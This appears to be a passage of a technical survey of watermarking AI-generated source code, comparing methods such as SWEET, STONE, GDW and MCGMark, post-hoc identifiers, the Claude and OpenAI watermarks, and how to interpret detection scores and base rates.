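A high-entropy token isn't necessarily safe to change. Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, sorted the tokens in Python programs by type and measured their entropy with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, another open coding model. Keywords such as `if`, `for` and `return` had the highest average entropy, at 2.81 on one set of problems and 1.58 on another. Names, numbers and other tokens outside the syntax averaged 1.98 and 1.11. SWEET would therefore treat keywords as good places for a watermark, although many of them determine what the program does.

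This seems to contradict the finding of Yu and colleagues that names and literal values have higher entropy than syntax. Both findings can be right, because Yu and colleagues grouped keywords with operators and brackets, which are far more common and much more predictable, and so probably lower the average. Keywords also seem less of a danger in practice than one would expect from the averages. At SWEET's best setting on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, only 12.6% of the tokens it selected were syntax, mostly delimiters and whitespace.

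STONE, Kim and colleagues' method, does not mark syntax tokens. The software first draws a provisional token. If this is a keyword, operator, delimiter, type name or whitespace, the software leaves the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it adds δ to the green tokens. It then draws the token that it writes. In `mean_positive`, the mark would be in the names, the numbers and the comment. The detector can identify these tokens from the code alone, without running a model. It checked the HumanEval+ programs in under 5 seconds, compared with about 35 for SWEET.

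Kim and colleagues tested three languages. In the table, the first number is a correctness score, which measures how often programs pass their tests, and the second is the AUROC.

| Problems | Green list | SWEET | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 0.499 / 0.831 | 0.502 / 0.867 | 0.571 / 0.982 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 0.573 / 0.523 | 0.574 / 0.710 | 0.587 / 0.777 |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 0.576 / 0.621 | 0.584 / 0.641 | 0.622 / 0.729 |
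| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 0.387 / 0.546 | 0.413 / 0.580 | 0.445 / 0.721 |

They also tested EWD, which marks code exactly as the plain green list does but gives high-entropy tokens more weight during detection. Its correctness scores were therefore identical, while AUROC rose from the green list's 0.831 to 0.965 on MBPP+ and from 0.523 to 0.730 on HumanEval+. Because a better detector doesn't reduce the number of working programs, it makes sense to improve detection before raising δ.

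STONE looks weaker in an outside test. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) ran its published software on HumanEval+ after correcting three errors, one of which had kept the same tokens on the green list throughout. With δ at 2, the AUROC was a respectable 0.869, but the detector found only 42.8% of the marked programs at a false positive rate of 1%, and 60.4% at 5%. With δ at 0.5, the value that Kim and colleagues used for these problems, the AUROC was about 0.64, compared with the 0.777 they reported. Choi, Gao and Duan used a smaller model, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

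This weakness doesn't show in the AUROC, which covers every threshold, including many that produce too many false alarms to be usable. A maintainer who checks thousands of contributions would care much more about the 42.8%.

Another practical limit, Choi and colleagues point out, is that STONE's detector needs the model's tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens), though not the model itself. A different tokeniser splits the same code differently, so the green lists no longer match. A provider with several families of models would need to test a file separately for each tokeniser.

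### Using the grammar to decide where and how strongly to mark

Yu and colleagues' own method, Grammar-Driven Watermark (GDW), marks syntax as well as names, but more gently. Before adding anything to a token's score, GDW checks whether the programming language's grammar allows that token next. A parser follows the program as the model writes it and tracks what could legally come next. The text so far is sometimes ambiguous. If it ends in `return`, for instance, that may be the complete keyword or the start of a name such as `return_value`, so GDW allows for both.

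Green tokens that would break the grammar get no help. Green syntax tokens get δ, and green names and literal values get λδ, where λ is 2 by default. The detector gives each token the same relative weight:

z = Σ r(gₜ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ r²)

Here gₜ is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The weight r is 1 for syntax tokens and λ for all other tokens. If r is 1 for every token, the formula becomes the ordinary green-token test.

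The grammar check prevents only syntax errors. Both `sum` and `mean` are legal after `return`, so the check would not have protected the program in Lee and colleagues' example. A dot is also legal after `for v in values`, because the programmer might be calling a method on the list.

To compare methods, Yu and colleagues varied the strength of each watermark and plotted detection against the pass rate. They measured detection by F1 at a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over the range of pass rates that all the methods covered. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and ordinary sampling, GDW scored 0.811, SWEET 0.784, the plain green list 0.745, SynthID-Text 0.702 and STONE 0.666. GDW also came first in Java (0.887) and Go (0.951).

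No method had an F1 score below 0.666, but a detector that flags every file would score almost exactly that if half the files were watermarked. A score near two thirds may therefore mean that the detector could barely tell watermarked files from the rest.

On HumanEval with StarCoder2-3B, the full GDW method scored 0.860. The score fell to 0.817 without the grammar check and to 0.800 when GDW treated syntax and names alike. The parser slows the model a little. GDW added 14% to the time per token, compared with about 5% for the green list and 22% for SynthID-Text.

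The published comparisons disagree about nearly every other method. STONE is the best in Kim and colleagues' tests and the worst or second worst in all 12 of Yu and colleagues' Python comparisons. CodeIP, which trains a separate model to predict what type of token should come next, is a close second to GDW in one of those 12 comparisons, with a score of 0.805. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CodeIP's marks were easy to detect, but the code it produced passed just 1.8% of HumanEval+ and none of the C++ problems. Each group was testing its own method against others, and the settings differed.

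The sampling method can also reverse the ranking. When Yu and colleagues repeated their tests with beam search, which develops several partial programs at once and keeps the most probable, the plain green list beat SWEET in all six Python comparisons. Beam search can probably drop a green choice that leads to a poor continuation a few tokens later, which would make SWEET's selectivity less useful. A provider would do best to test the candidate watermarks on its own model with its own sampling settings.

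### HeavyWater and SimplexWater

Tsur and colleagues asked, more generally, how much signal a distortion-free watermark can provide when a model is nearly certain of the next token. They describe a watermark as a scoring table. At each step, the key produces a value s, and the table gives each possible next token a score that depends on s. The software favours high-scoring tokens, and the detector averages the scores of the tokens in a file. The larger the gap between the averages for marked and unmarked text, the easier the mark is to detect.

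Suppose that every score is either 0 or 1 and that the most probable token can have a probability as high as λ, where λ is at least one half. (This λ has nothing to do with GDW's.) Tsur and colleagues prove that no such watermark can guarantee a gap larger than

m(1 − λ) / (2(m − 1))

where m is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a large vocabulary this is very close to (1 − λ)/2. If λ is 0.5, the gap is 0.25, and about 22 tokens are enough to reach a z of 2.33 on average. If λ is 0.99, the gap is 0.005, and it takes about 54,000. Better design helps at the uncertain tokens, but it can't make colons informative.

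SimplexWater reaches this limit. It numbers the tokens, writes each token's number and s in binary, and counts the positions where both have a 1. The token's score is 1 if the count is odd. The watermark can favour one token over another only when their scores differ, and under this rule any two tokens' scores differ for slightly more than half of the values of s. For each s, the software moves as much probability as it can to tokens with a score of 1, while keeping each token's average probability over all values of s equal to the probability the model gave it.

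HeavyWater allows scores other than 0 and 1. It draws the scores in its table at random from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values. Aaronson's watermark is a special case in which the scores come from the Gumbel distribution. Tsur and colleagues prove that distributions with heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values, give a larger gap when s has many possible values. They chose the lognormal distribution because it worked best in practice.

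They tested both methods with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured detection by the p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score as high. In one coding test, replacing the green list with one of their methods while keeping the same way of generating s improved −log₁₀ p by up to 250%, so a p-value of one in 100 could fall as low as one in 10 million.

But their main results measure damage by how improbable the marked text is under the original model, rather than by whether programs pass tests. Most of the experiments also use a counter to produce a fresh s for every token. This gives the clean randomness the theory assumes, but if someone inserts a token near the top of a file, every later position shifts. A version that derives s from the preceding tokens avoids this problem, but its randomness is less clean.

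### Training the model to write marked code

A provider can also train the model itself to add the watermark. *SWaRL* does this with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes it more likely to produce ones that score well. For each problem, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B writes up to four programs. The software compiles each program and runs its tests, while a second model, the detector, estimates how likely the program is to carry the watermark. The tests make up 60% of the score and the detector's estimate makes up 40%. A penalty keeps the code-writing model close to its original behaviour. The detector also trains periodically on new programs, so the two models develop the watermark together.

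The training changes only a small add-on to the model's weights. Sampling works as usual, without green lists, and the trained detector replaces the key.

The table shows the Python results.

| Method | HumanEval pass rate | HumanEval AUROC | MBPP pass rate | MBPP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 55.2% | – | 52.5% | – |
| Green list | 30.8% | 0.771 | 25.5% | 0.890 |
| SWEET | 42.0% | 0.798 | 35.5% | 0.898 |
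| SWaRL | 58.2% | 0.725 | 53.4% | 0.908 |

SWaRL's programs pass slightly more tests than the unmarked ones, but the unmarked model did not get the extra training on test results, so the difference is not evidence that the watermark improves code. A fairer comparison would give the unmarked model that training without the reward for marking.

The comparison is also harsh on SWEET, which lost 13 percentage points on HumanEval here but less than one in Lee and colleagues' tests. Here, SWEET ran at a single strong setting (δ = 3) with little randomness in the sampling. A weaker setting would have preserved more working programs but made the watermark harder to detect.

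The detector learns to distinguish the model's programs from other code, so it may partly recognise the model's ordinary habits rather than anything the training added. It also has no equivalent of the z formula, which predicts a false positive rate before any testing. A provider would have to measure the rate on a large amount of unmarked code, and again when people's coding habits change.

*Adaptive Code Watermarking Through Reinforcement Learning* presents CodeTracer, which trains a small companion model to decide where and how to place the mark. The training again uses feedback on correctness and detectability. Detection requires neither the prompt nor the full model that wrote the code.

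Some newer methods, including the one in *SynMark* (2026), also embed a payload during generation. *SynMark* warns that earlier marks in tokens or grammar remain sensitive to renaming and restructuring.

### What theory can promise when entropy is low

Cryptographers have a stricter standard than "distortion-free". They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text, even after seeing many samples. One early undetectable scheme works at very low entropy, but a large block of text has to survive unchanged for the watermark to be detected. Later schemes tolerate many more changes but need a lot of entropy per token, and the amount grows with the vocabulary size or the security level.

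*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that a much weaker condition is enough. In a sufficiently long stretch of text, a share of the tokens must each have at least one bit of empirical entropy, which means that the model gave the token it chose a probability of 50% or less. The share can be small, but it must not shrink as the text gets longer. Under this condition, the paper's watermark is undetectable and survives the random replacement of just under half of the tokens.

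The method hides a long, random-looking string of bits that a key holder can recover even when many of the bits are wrong. A keyed hash function assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. To hide one bit, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. If their values differ, it writes the one that matches the bit. If their values are the same, it writes either one, which may not match the bit. This is much like one round of SynthID-Text's tournament.

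At a token with one bit of entropy, the two candidates differ at least half of the time, and when they differ, the hash function gives them different bits half of the time. The software can therefore choose the right bit in at least a quarter of cases. Half of the remaining cases match by chance, so at least 5/8 of the bits match overall. At a near-certain token, the candidates are usually identical, and only about half of the bits match. If a fifth of all tokens meet the entropy condition, about 52.5% of all bits match. This is enough for a long text, but the theorem does not show that 200 tokens are enough.

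The guarantee depends on an assumption called the subexponential hardness of learning parity with noise. Roughly, it says that solving a large set of yes-or-no equations is very slow when some of the answers are wrong. Resistance to other changes takes more:

- For random deletions as well as replacements, Mazor and colleagues also assume that the errors from the embedding process look random. They consider this kind of assumption unrealistic for most ordinary writing, where the entropy varies and phrases recur.
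- For a small share of deliberate insertions, deletions and replacements, they rely on a newer and less standard conjecture about "permuted codes", and enough of the entire output must have entropy. The tolerable share of edits shrinks roughly with the fourth power of the share of uncertain tokens. If that share is a fifth, the fourth power is 0.0016, or about one token in 600, before constants and smaller factors.

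Code may well meet the entropy condition, because any choice would qualify at roughly a tenth of the steps in Tsur and colleagues' measurements. At that share, though, only a little over 51% of the hidden bits would match, so a long file might carry such a mark, but a function the size of `mean_positive` almost certainly could not.

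## Marking finished code and adding an identifier

A company that cannot control a model's sampling can still watermark the finished code by making small changes that don't affect what the code does. This works on code written by any model or by a person. Each change can also carry one bit of an identifier, such as a model version.

Another option is to ask for the mark in the prompt, as *PromptMark* (2026) does for closed models such as Gemini and Claude. Its instructions steer the model towards names that begin with certain letters. A detector can look for an excess of those letters, much as the green-token test looks for green tokens. *PromptMark* alters only names that can change without breaking the program.

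### Five bits in one function

The function `mean_positive` has five places where either of two forms would do. The marking software and the detector need to agree which form means 0 and which means 1:

| Place | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the running sum | `running_total` | `runningTotal` |
| Comparison | `0 < v` | `v > 0` |
| Adding to the sum | `x = x + v` | `x += v` |
| Adding to the counter | `count = count + 1` | `count += 1` |
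| Returning the result | `if`/`else` block | one-line conditional |

Suppose that model version 18 wrote the function. In binary, 18 is 10010, so the software chooses these forms:

```python
def mean_positive(values):
    # average of the readings above zero
    runningTotal = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if 0 < v:
            runningTotal = runningTotal + v
            count += 1
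    if count:
        return runningTotal / count
    else:
        return 0
```

The detector converts the file into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure without its spacing. It then finds the five places in the same order and reads 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. It doesn't need the original function or the model, and an automatic formatter that changes only the layout can't affect the result. In a real system, a secret key would also scramble the order of the bits.

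Using all five bits to distinguish 32 versions leaves none to show that anyone marked the function. In the unmarked original, the name `total` fits both naming styles and the other four places read 1111, so the detector would report version 15 or 31. A useful mark needs extra bits to rule out such accidental matches.

The two forms also have to be interchangeable. `x += v` and `x = x + v` do the same thing with numbers, but with lists the first changes the existing list and the second makes a new one. Swapping them may therefore change the program's behavior if another part of it is using the old list.

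### Letting a language model pick the changes

Hand-written rules usually need separate work for each programming language. CodeMark-LLM, later renamed CLASP, avoids this by having a language model make the changes. *CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the permitted changes into four families: names, loops, arithmetic and code organisation. In the basic version, a function carries four bits. The language model encodes a 1 by applying a suitable change, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and a 0 by leaving the code alone.

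Because a 0 leaves no trace, the detector has to compare the code with its original, which it finds by searching the owner's archive for the closest match. An AI provider would therefore have to store every function it marks. With that archive, the provider could often recognise a function without any watermark, so the bits would be most useful for telling apart copies of the same function that went to different customers.

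In C++, Java, JavaScript and Python, over 99% of the marked programs passed their tests, and the detector read between 97.9% and 99.7% of the bits correctly. With GPT-4o, marking a function took about 3.3 seconds, reading the mark took 1.3 seconds, and the cost was a fifth of a cent. Some of the permitted changes look risky. For example, replacing `a/b` with `a*(1/b)` gives zero in Java whenever `a` and `b` are whole numbers and `b` is greater than 1. The language model is supposed to detect unsafe changes, and the test results suggest it usually does.

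On a set of Java functions, renaming every variable lowered the share of correct bits only from 97% to 95%. When another language model rewrote the code, the share fell to between 77% and 83%. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but if the errors were independent, all four bits would be right in only about 35% to 49% of functions.

RoSeMary trains a neural network to make the changes. According to Choi and colleagues, the network is based on CodeT5, an older code model, and hides a four-bit signature in names and syntax. RoSeMary also uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a key holder prove that a program carries the signature without revealing the signature. Its designers report an AUROC of 0.97 and verification within 120 milliseconds. But four bits allow only 16 signatures, so about one unmarked program in 16 will match a given signature by chance.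 Choi and colleagues could not test RoSeMary because its designers had not released the software or the trained weights.

### Rephrasing code with a watermarked model

Any watermark that works during sampling can also be added to finished code by having a second model rewrite the code and insert the mark as it writes. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta studied this approach in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). It worked well on books and encyclopedia articles, and they also tested it on 1,138 short Python programs from HumanEval and MBPP.

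Of the watermarks compared, the one based on the Gumbel-max trick gave the best results on code. The table shows its results with Llama models of four sizes. A higher temperature makes sampling more random. The detection figures cover only programs that passed their tests, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Temperature 1.0: passed tests | Temperature 1.0: mark detected | Temperature 1.4: passed tests | Temperature 1.4: mark detected |
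|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1% | 16% | 29% |
| 3 | 81% | 1% | 53% | 13% |
| 8 | 92% | 3% | 71% | 29% |
| 70 | 92% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The programs were correct before the rewriting, so a 92% pass rate means the rewriting broke about one in twelve. The 8-billion-parameter model at the higher temperature has the best combined result in the table, but only about 21% of its programs both work and carry a detectable mark (71% × 29%). The largest model breaks few programs, but it usually gives one token nearly all the probability, which leaves almost no room for the watermark.

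The detection figures leave out broken programs. With those included, the smallest model's detection rate at the higher temperature was 72%, largely because broken programs often repeat themselves and repetition inflates the score. A company could keep rewriting each program until it passes its tests, but it would need tests for every program it marks.

In one successful example, an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote a function that checks for non-prime numbers, mainly by renaming its variables. The function still worked, and its p-value was about 0.003, which would still miss the study's threshold of 0.001.

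### Why a longer identifier needs error correction

Small per-bit error rates add up over a long identifier. CodeMark-LLM's detector read 97.85% of the bits correctly in Python code. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 24-bit identifier would be read without error only about 59% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to add a check bit that makes the total number of 1s even. For 10010 the check bit is 0, and the name of the counter in `mean_positive` could hold it. If a programmer renames `runningTotal` to `subtotal`, which fits both naming styles, the detector has a blank in the first position. The other five bits contain a single 1, so the missing bit must also be 1. But if the programmer turns `0 < v` into `v > 0`, the number of 1s becomes odd, which reveals that there is an error but not where it is. A wrong bit is harder to repair than a blank because the detector has to find it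 first. Reed–Solomon codes, a standard family also used in QR codes, need twice as much spare capacity to correct an error as to fill a blank.

Choi and colleagues combine check bits with repetition in what they call a spread-spectrum watermark. It carries 24 bits, enough for a four-character name such as "gpt4" at six bits per character.

1. The software puts the code into a standard form, so that the detector will later find the same places in the same order. It lengthens short names where it can, for instance from `n` to `n_count`.
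2. It adds 8, 16 or 32 check bits to the 24-bit name, which makes 32, 40 or 56 bits in total.
3. The key assigns every available place in the file to one of these bits. If there are more places than bits, several places carry the same bit.
4. The software rewrites each place to match its bit. A variable carries two bits, because its name can follow any of four styles (`num_val`, `numVal`, `NumVal` or `NUM_VAL`). Eight kinds of structural choice, such as the direction of a comparison or the order of two operands, carry one bit each.
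5. The detector takes a majority vote for each bit. A tie counts as a blank, and the check bits fill in the blanks.

All this takes space. Python files with room for 32 to 39 bits averaged 42 lines, and those with room for 56 to 87 bits averaged 94. `mean_positive` has room for perhaps a dozen bits, so it can't hold even the shortest version.

The software recovered the identifier from all 1,750 unedited files in the test. The table shows how often it succeeded after three kinds of edit.

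| Average file length | Bits stored | 8 variables renamed | Order of operands changed throughout | 10% of places flipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 lines | 32 | 1.6% | 41.6% | 9.8% |
| 94 lines | 32 | 59.6% | 70.4% | 44.8% |
| 94 lines | 56 | 97.6% | 29.9% | – |
| 463 lines | 32 | 99.6% | 81.6% | 94.1% |

The two rows for 94-line files show that extra check bits make the mark much more resistant to renaming but more vulnerable to changing every operand order. This is because the same number of places is spread over more bits, so each bit gets fewer votes. A very long file has enough votes for the short version to survive most edits. Code from AI models fell in between. With 32 bits stored, the identifier survived eight renamed variables in 59% of GPT-4.1's programs, which averaged 109 lines, and in 24% of Llama 4's shorter ones.

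Rewriting the code with any of four strong language models left the mark readable in at most 1.6% of files. The older GPT-3.5-turbo left it readable in 33%, often because it kept some of the original names. Choi and colleagues also prove that no mark made of meaning-preserving changes can survive a rewriter whose output depends only on what the program does. CodeMark-LLM scores much higher after rewriting, at 77% to 83%, but that score counts single bits instead of whole identifiers, and CodeMark-LLM's detector can consult the original code.

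It is less certain that the marked programs still work. Choi and colleagues checked that all 1,750 files still parse, which rules out little besides syntax errors. Swapping operands is harmless when a program adds numbers, but when it joins text, `first + last` and `last + first` give different results. The software also writes the finished file with a standard Python function that discards comments, so restoring them would take an extra step. The marked code can also look odd. In one example, `num_val % i == 0` becomes `0 == NumVal % i`, which many reviewers would want to change back.

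### What the identifier should name

A payload could identify a model version, a customer or even a single session. The number of bits it needs depends on how many things it must distinguish. Ten bits are enough for 1,000 model versions, while distinguishing 100 million accounts takes 27.

Longer payloads are becoming practical for ordinary text. Applications increasingly need to store user IDs or timestamps in the mark, according to *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026). *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) turns each payload into a longer string from a secret list, and the detector picks the string closest to what it reads. This method recovers 16 to 24 bits almost perfectly from 200 tokens. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovers a full 32-bit message from 200 tokens in 89.8% of cases, and a 16-bit message in 86% after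 someone replaces a tenth of the tokens. All of these methods add the mark during generation, and 200 tokens of code would probably hold far less.

A model version is useful when something is wrong with the model. If one release tends to write a particular security flaw, a company can search its software for code from that release, and an investigator knows which provider to contact. A school that allows some AI tools and forbids others can see which one a student used. None of this requires knowing who typed the request, and an error usually does limited harm, such as an unnecessary audit. (In the school's case, a mistake could still hurt a student.)

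With a user identifier, an investigator who finds a password-stealing program could learn which account requested it. The provider may have payment details or login records for that account. If the provider had kept every answer, it could search its archive instead, but an identifier would still help after the provider had deleted the answers.

### Tracing malicious code to an account

*MCGMark* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds its identifier while the model generates the code, so only whoever runs the model can use it. At each marked token, it splits the vocabulary into two halves. The model must choose from the first half if the next bit of the identifier is 1, and from the second if it is 0. When a few tokens are far more probable than the rest, MCGMark may allow one from the wrong half to avoid damaging the program, and it records the exception in a correction bit.

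Half of the mark's 24 bits are correction bits, which leaves 12 bits to identify the user. That is enough for 4,096 accounts, far too few for a popular service. The correction bits repair only the exceptions that the software itself made. To withstand later edits, MCGMark repeats the whole mark if the program is long enough and avoids the parts of a program that people can easily change, including names, comments, numbers, assignments and comparisons. Avoiding those parts would exclude nearly every line of `mean_positive`.

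Ning and colleagues tested MCGMark on 406 requests for malicious code, with a limit of 400 tokens per answer. Across three models, it embedded the whole mark in 85% of the answers. It marked 361 of DeepSeek-Coder's programs, and the detector read 353 of those marks correctly. Most embedding failures involved programs that were too short or had too many excluded lines. A limit of 2,048 tokens would have raised DeepSeek-Coder's embedding rate from 89% to about 94%. About 95% of marks survived simple edits such as renaming variables and deleting comments. Generation took seven to ten times as long as usual.

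Ning and colleagues found that the marked programs had low similarity to the unmarked versions (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also asked ten developers to pick out the marked program in each of 50 pairs. The developers were right 47.8% of the time, so they evidently couldn't see the mark. Ning and colleagues did not run the marked programs, so they did not check whether programs that looked normal still worked.

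### Blaming the wrong person

A bigger problem for an investigator is that MCGMark's detector could link unmarked code to a customer. If a file has room for only one copy of the 24 bits, the detector returns whatever it reads. A human-written program of the right length could therefore produce a user number, which would belong to a customer if the provider had issued all 4,096. Ning and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for human-written code and leave such code out of their tests.

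The spread-spectrum mark would have a similar weakness if it stored user numbers. Its theoretical false positive rate is one in 17 million, and it raised no false alarms on 1,750 unmarked files (which shows only that the rate is probably below 0.2%). But the theoretical rate applies to a search for one identifier. If every 24-bit number belonged to a customer, any reading that satisfied the check bits would match a customer. With eight check bits, a random reading does so about once in 256 tries, and more often if there are ties. Among 10,000 unmarked files, roughly 39 would be attributed to a customer who had nothing to do with them. With 32 check bits, the chance falls to about one in four billion, but the file has to be long enough to hold 56 bits. Gloaguen and colleagues propose a confidence score for each bit, which would at least show an investigator how reliable a reading is.

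A correct reading of the mark can also lead to the wrong person. Suppose Ada asks a model for a function that uploads files, then publishes that function in an open-source library. A criminal copies it into a program that steals documents. The mark identifies Ada's account, but she has done nothing wrong. The criminal could choose her code deliberately to implicate her, and wouldn't need the key, because copying the code also copies the mark. Marks from shared or stolen accounts can also point to the wrong person. An identifier can therefore give an investigator somewhere to start, but other evidence has to connect the account holder to the crime. Choi and colleagues say that a watermark should not be the sole basis for legal or academic sanctions.

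The privacy risk applies to everyone who uses the service. MCGMark marks all code, whatever its purpose, because harmless code can later become part of a malicious program. Code that people publish anonymously, perhaps to avoid retaliation from an employer or a government, would contain an identifier they couldn't see. Whoever controlled the detector could also link projects that one person published under different names. Choi and colleagues warn that watermarks could covertly track individual developers, and that a detection service could be used for surveillance if it logged and compared requests. They want providers to announce that they mark code and to publish the total number of detection requests.

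A provider could reduce the risk by using temporary random numbers, deleting the list that links them to accounts after a few months, and requiring a court order to consult it. Even so, identifying the model version rather than the user seems the better default, and Anthropic's watermark for Claude carries no user data. The criminals whom user identifiers are meant to catch have a strong reason to use downloaded models that add no mark, while most ordinary customers would keep using the marked service.

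## Detecting a watermark and testing whether it survives editing

To test code for a watermark, a person needs either the key or access to a detector that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their keys private and choose who may use their detectors. Even for someone with access, how reliable a result is depends on the length of the code, later edits, and how common watermarked code is among the files that people check.

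### Claude's watermark

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a keyed tournament. Anthropic adds it at the model level, so it should be present in output from any product, including the coding agent Claude Code and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region.

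Every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 has supported the mark from launch. Anthropic has been adding it to older models, but their support is less complete. Anthropic lists three kinds of support: text marks in its own products, text marks through cloud partners, and signed metadata in files. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have only one. Sonnet 4.6 has all three, but its text may lack a reliable mark if the user changes the randomness settings. Anyone testing a file from early 2026 should first check whether the model that may have written it was adding a mark at the time.

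Anthropic uses the example "2 + 2 =" to explain why the watermark is weak in code. Only one continuation is right, which leaves no room for a mark, and much of a program is like this. Proofreading poses a similar problem because only the corrections can carry the mark. The same must be true of many jobs that people give to coding agents. If Claude Code fixes a bug by changing two lines of a 300-line file, only those two lines can carry a mark, and they will almost never contain enough of it to detect.

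Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini models to check whether the method harms quality. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for unmarked answers. Ratings of chat answers are weak evidence of whether generated programs pass their tests, but a method that preserves the model's average probabilities should do little harm to code.

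Neither of Anthropic's two explanations of the watermark gives a detection rate. The closest evidence for code comes from a test by Park and colleagues on a small model. SynthID-Text ranked watermarked Python above human-written Python only 67% of the time.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It too puts a statistical signal into the model's word choices. *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper on a competing method, cites OpenAI's technical report under a title that calls textGrain "entropy-calibrated". The term suggests that the method accounts for how much choice the model has at each token.

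OpenAI's rollout is narrower than Anthropic's. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI marks text for eligible users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, on all plans in the European Union. Elsewhere the mark is off by default. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere in the world, but only for some models.

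Whether textGrain marks source code is unconfirmed. Bonk (2026) says it does in the headline *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. But OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes it as a way to mark generated text, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, notes that the company's documents do not specify which Codex output is eligible. The EU's duty exempts source code, so OpenAI could comply by marking only the explanations and summaries that Codex writes for people to read. It would therefore be unwise to draw conclusions from the absence of a mark in a Python file from Codex.

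OpenAI has published detection rates, but Anthropic's explanations do not include any. According to Rijo, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the rates for mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice, as "substantially lower". Changing 25% of the words reduced detection to 17%. All of these figures are for text, not source code. Like mathematics, code allows less freedom in word choice than psychology does, so its detection rates are probably lower too.

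### Checking one program

Suppose that a university course forbids Claude, and an instructor wants to test a student's 300-line program.

The first step is to apply for access to a detector. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output can also apply. The university has a good chance of getting access, but an open-source maintainer may not qualify, although Anthropic plans to widen access. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI mark. Neither company's detector can find the other's mark.

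Next, the instructor should remove the starter code that the course gave to everyone, because it adds noise but no signal, and submit the rest of the program as the student handed it in, including the comments. Running a formatter first could alter the tokens. If the student used Git, an early version may have a stronger watermark than the final one.

Whether 300 lines are enough depends on the detector. OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens gives a rough starting point. Suppose only a fifth of the tokens in code offer as much choice as those in psychology text, and the rest offer none. A detector that could pick out the useful fifth would need five times as many tokens to do equally well, or 1,000. A detector that averaged over all tokens would need 25 times as many, or 5,000, because the average signal per token would be a fifth as large and the score grows only with the square root of the length.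 At ten tokens a line, the first detector would need 100 lines and the second 500, so the student's 300-line program would be long enough for the first but not the second.

The third step is to interpret the score. A score just above a 1% threshold means that about one unmarked program in 100 would score at least as high. It does not mean a 99% chance that Claude wrote the program. Anthropic says that a key holder can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude", but to do this the instructor needs some idea of how many students used Claude, as well as the score.

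Also, the 1% false positive rate may not apply to code. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, every configuration of that watermark needs a detector trained to recognise it. If the training examples were mostly prose, the rate on programs could be quite different, particularly because code is repetitive. The instructor can check by running the detector on programs that cannot contain the mark, ideally student work from before the provider began using the key. If 300 such programs produce no false alarms, the false positive rate on code is probably below 1%.

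If the score is high, the instructor can fairly write: "This program scored above the threshold for Claude's watermark, as about 1% of unmarked programs would. Claude probably wrote or processed part of it." The result does not show how large that part was. The student might have written the program in Java and asked Claude to translate it into Python. Anthropic says Claude's translations carry the mark because Claude chooses every word. The instructor would have to decide whether that breaks the course's rules.

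### How often a flag is right

The table applies the published figures for textGrain to 10,000 files to show how much the results depend on the base rate. It assumes that the figures hold for code and uses a false positive rate of 1% throughout.

| Marked files | True positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a tenth) | 80% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
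| 100 (a hundredth) | 80% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 1,000 (a tenth) | 17%, after editing | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 100 (a hundredth) | 17%, after editing | 17 | 99 | 15% |

A flag is right about 90% of the time when a tenth of the files carry the mark, but only about 45% of the time when a hundredth do, so most of the people flagged in that case submitted unmarked work. The last two rows show that editing hides marked files and also makes the remaining flags less reliable, because there are fewer correct flags while the false alarm rate stays the same.

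A stricter threshold reduces false flags proportionally more than correct ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector that catches 80% of marked files at a false positive rate of 1% catches about 53% at a rate of 0.1%. Among 10,000 files, 1% of them marked, the stricter threshold would produce about 53 correct flags and 10 false ones, so about 84% of the flags would be right. A university that might punish a student should probably accept the lower detection rate. A researcher who only wants to estimate how much code comes from Claude can keep the looser threshold and correct the total for false alarms.

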